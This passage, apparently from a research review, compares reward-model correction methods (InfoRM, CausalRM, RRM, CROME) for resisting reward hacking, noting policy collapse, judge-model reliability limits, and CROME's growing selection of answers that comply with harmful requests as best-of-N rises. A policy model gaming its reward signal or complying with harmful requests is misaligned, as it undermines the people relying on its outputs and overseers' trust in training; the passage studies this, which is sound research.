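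Tests on fixed data gave little indication of how much worse the trained policy would be. InfoRM ranked 66.1% of the labelled mathematics pairs correctly, only 1.8 points below the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with it finished almost 20 points below the one trained with the ordinary model.

The collapse may be due more to this set-up than to information bottlenecks in general. Yang and colleagues ran InfoRM with a bottleneck strength of 0.1, as recommended in the InfoRM paper, while CausalRM's corresponding setting was 0.001. When they raised CausalRM's setting to 0.01, its accuracy fell. InfoRM might have done better with similar tuning. In Duan and colleagues' PPO experiments, policies trained with InfoRM neither collapsed nor improved, finishing within 0.2 points of their starting models' average benchmark scores.

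CausalRM also did better on dialogue, but the judge there is less reliable. Qwen3-Max compared the policies with the starting model throughout training, and Yang and colleagues don't describe any adjustment for length. Two other judge models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-k2.5, also judged CausalRM's final policy better than the baselines'. The final ranking is therefore less likely to reflect a quirk of one judge, although all three could favour the same style. The additional judges assessed only the final policies, so their results can't confirm that CausalRM improved more steadily during training.

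#### Different kinds of quality can peak at different times

Most of the other best-of-N tests of corrected rewards reach only small KL divergences. Choosing from 8 answers corresponds to a KL divergence of 1.2, and choosing from 64 to about 3.2. RRM's length-controlled win rate was still rising at N = 64, so its reward remained useful up to that point, but the test doesn't show where the win rate would peak.

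CROME's results suggest that a single overall score can also miss a decline that has already begun. CROME more often selected answers that complied with harmful requests as N rose to 32 (a KL divergence of only 2.5), even though its lead over the ordinary reward model in general comparisons kept growing.
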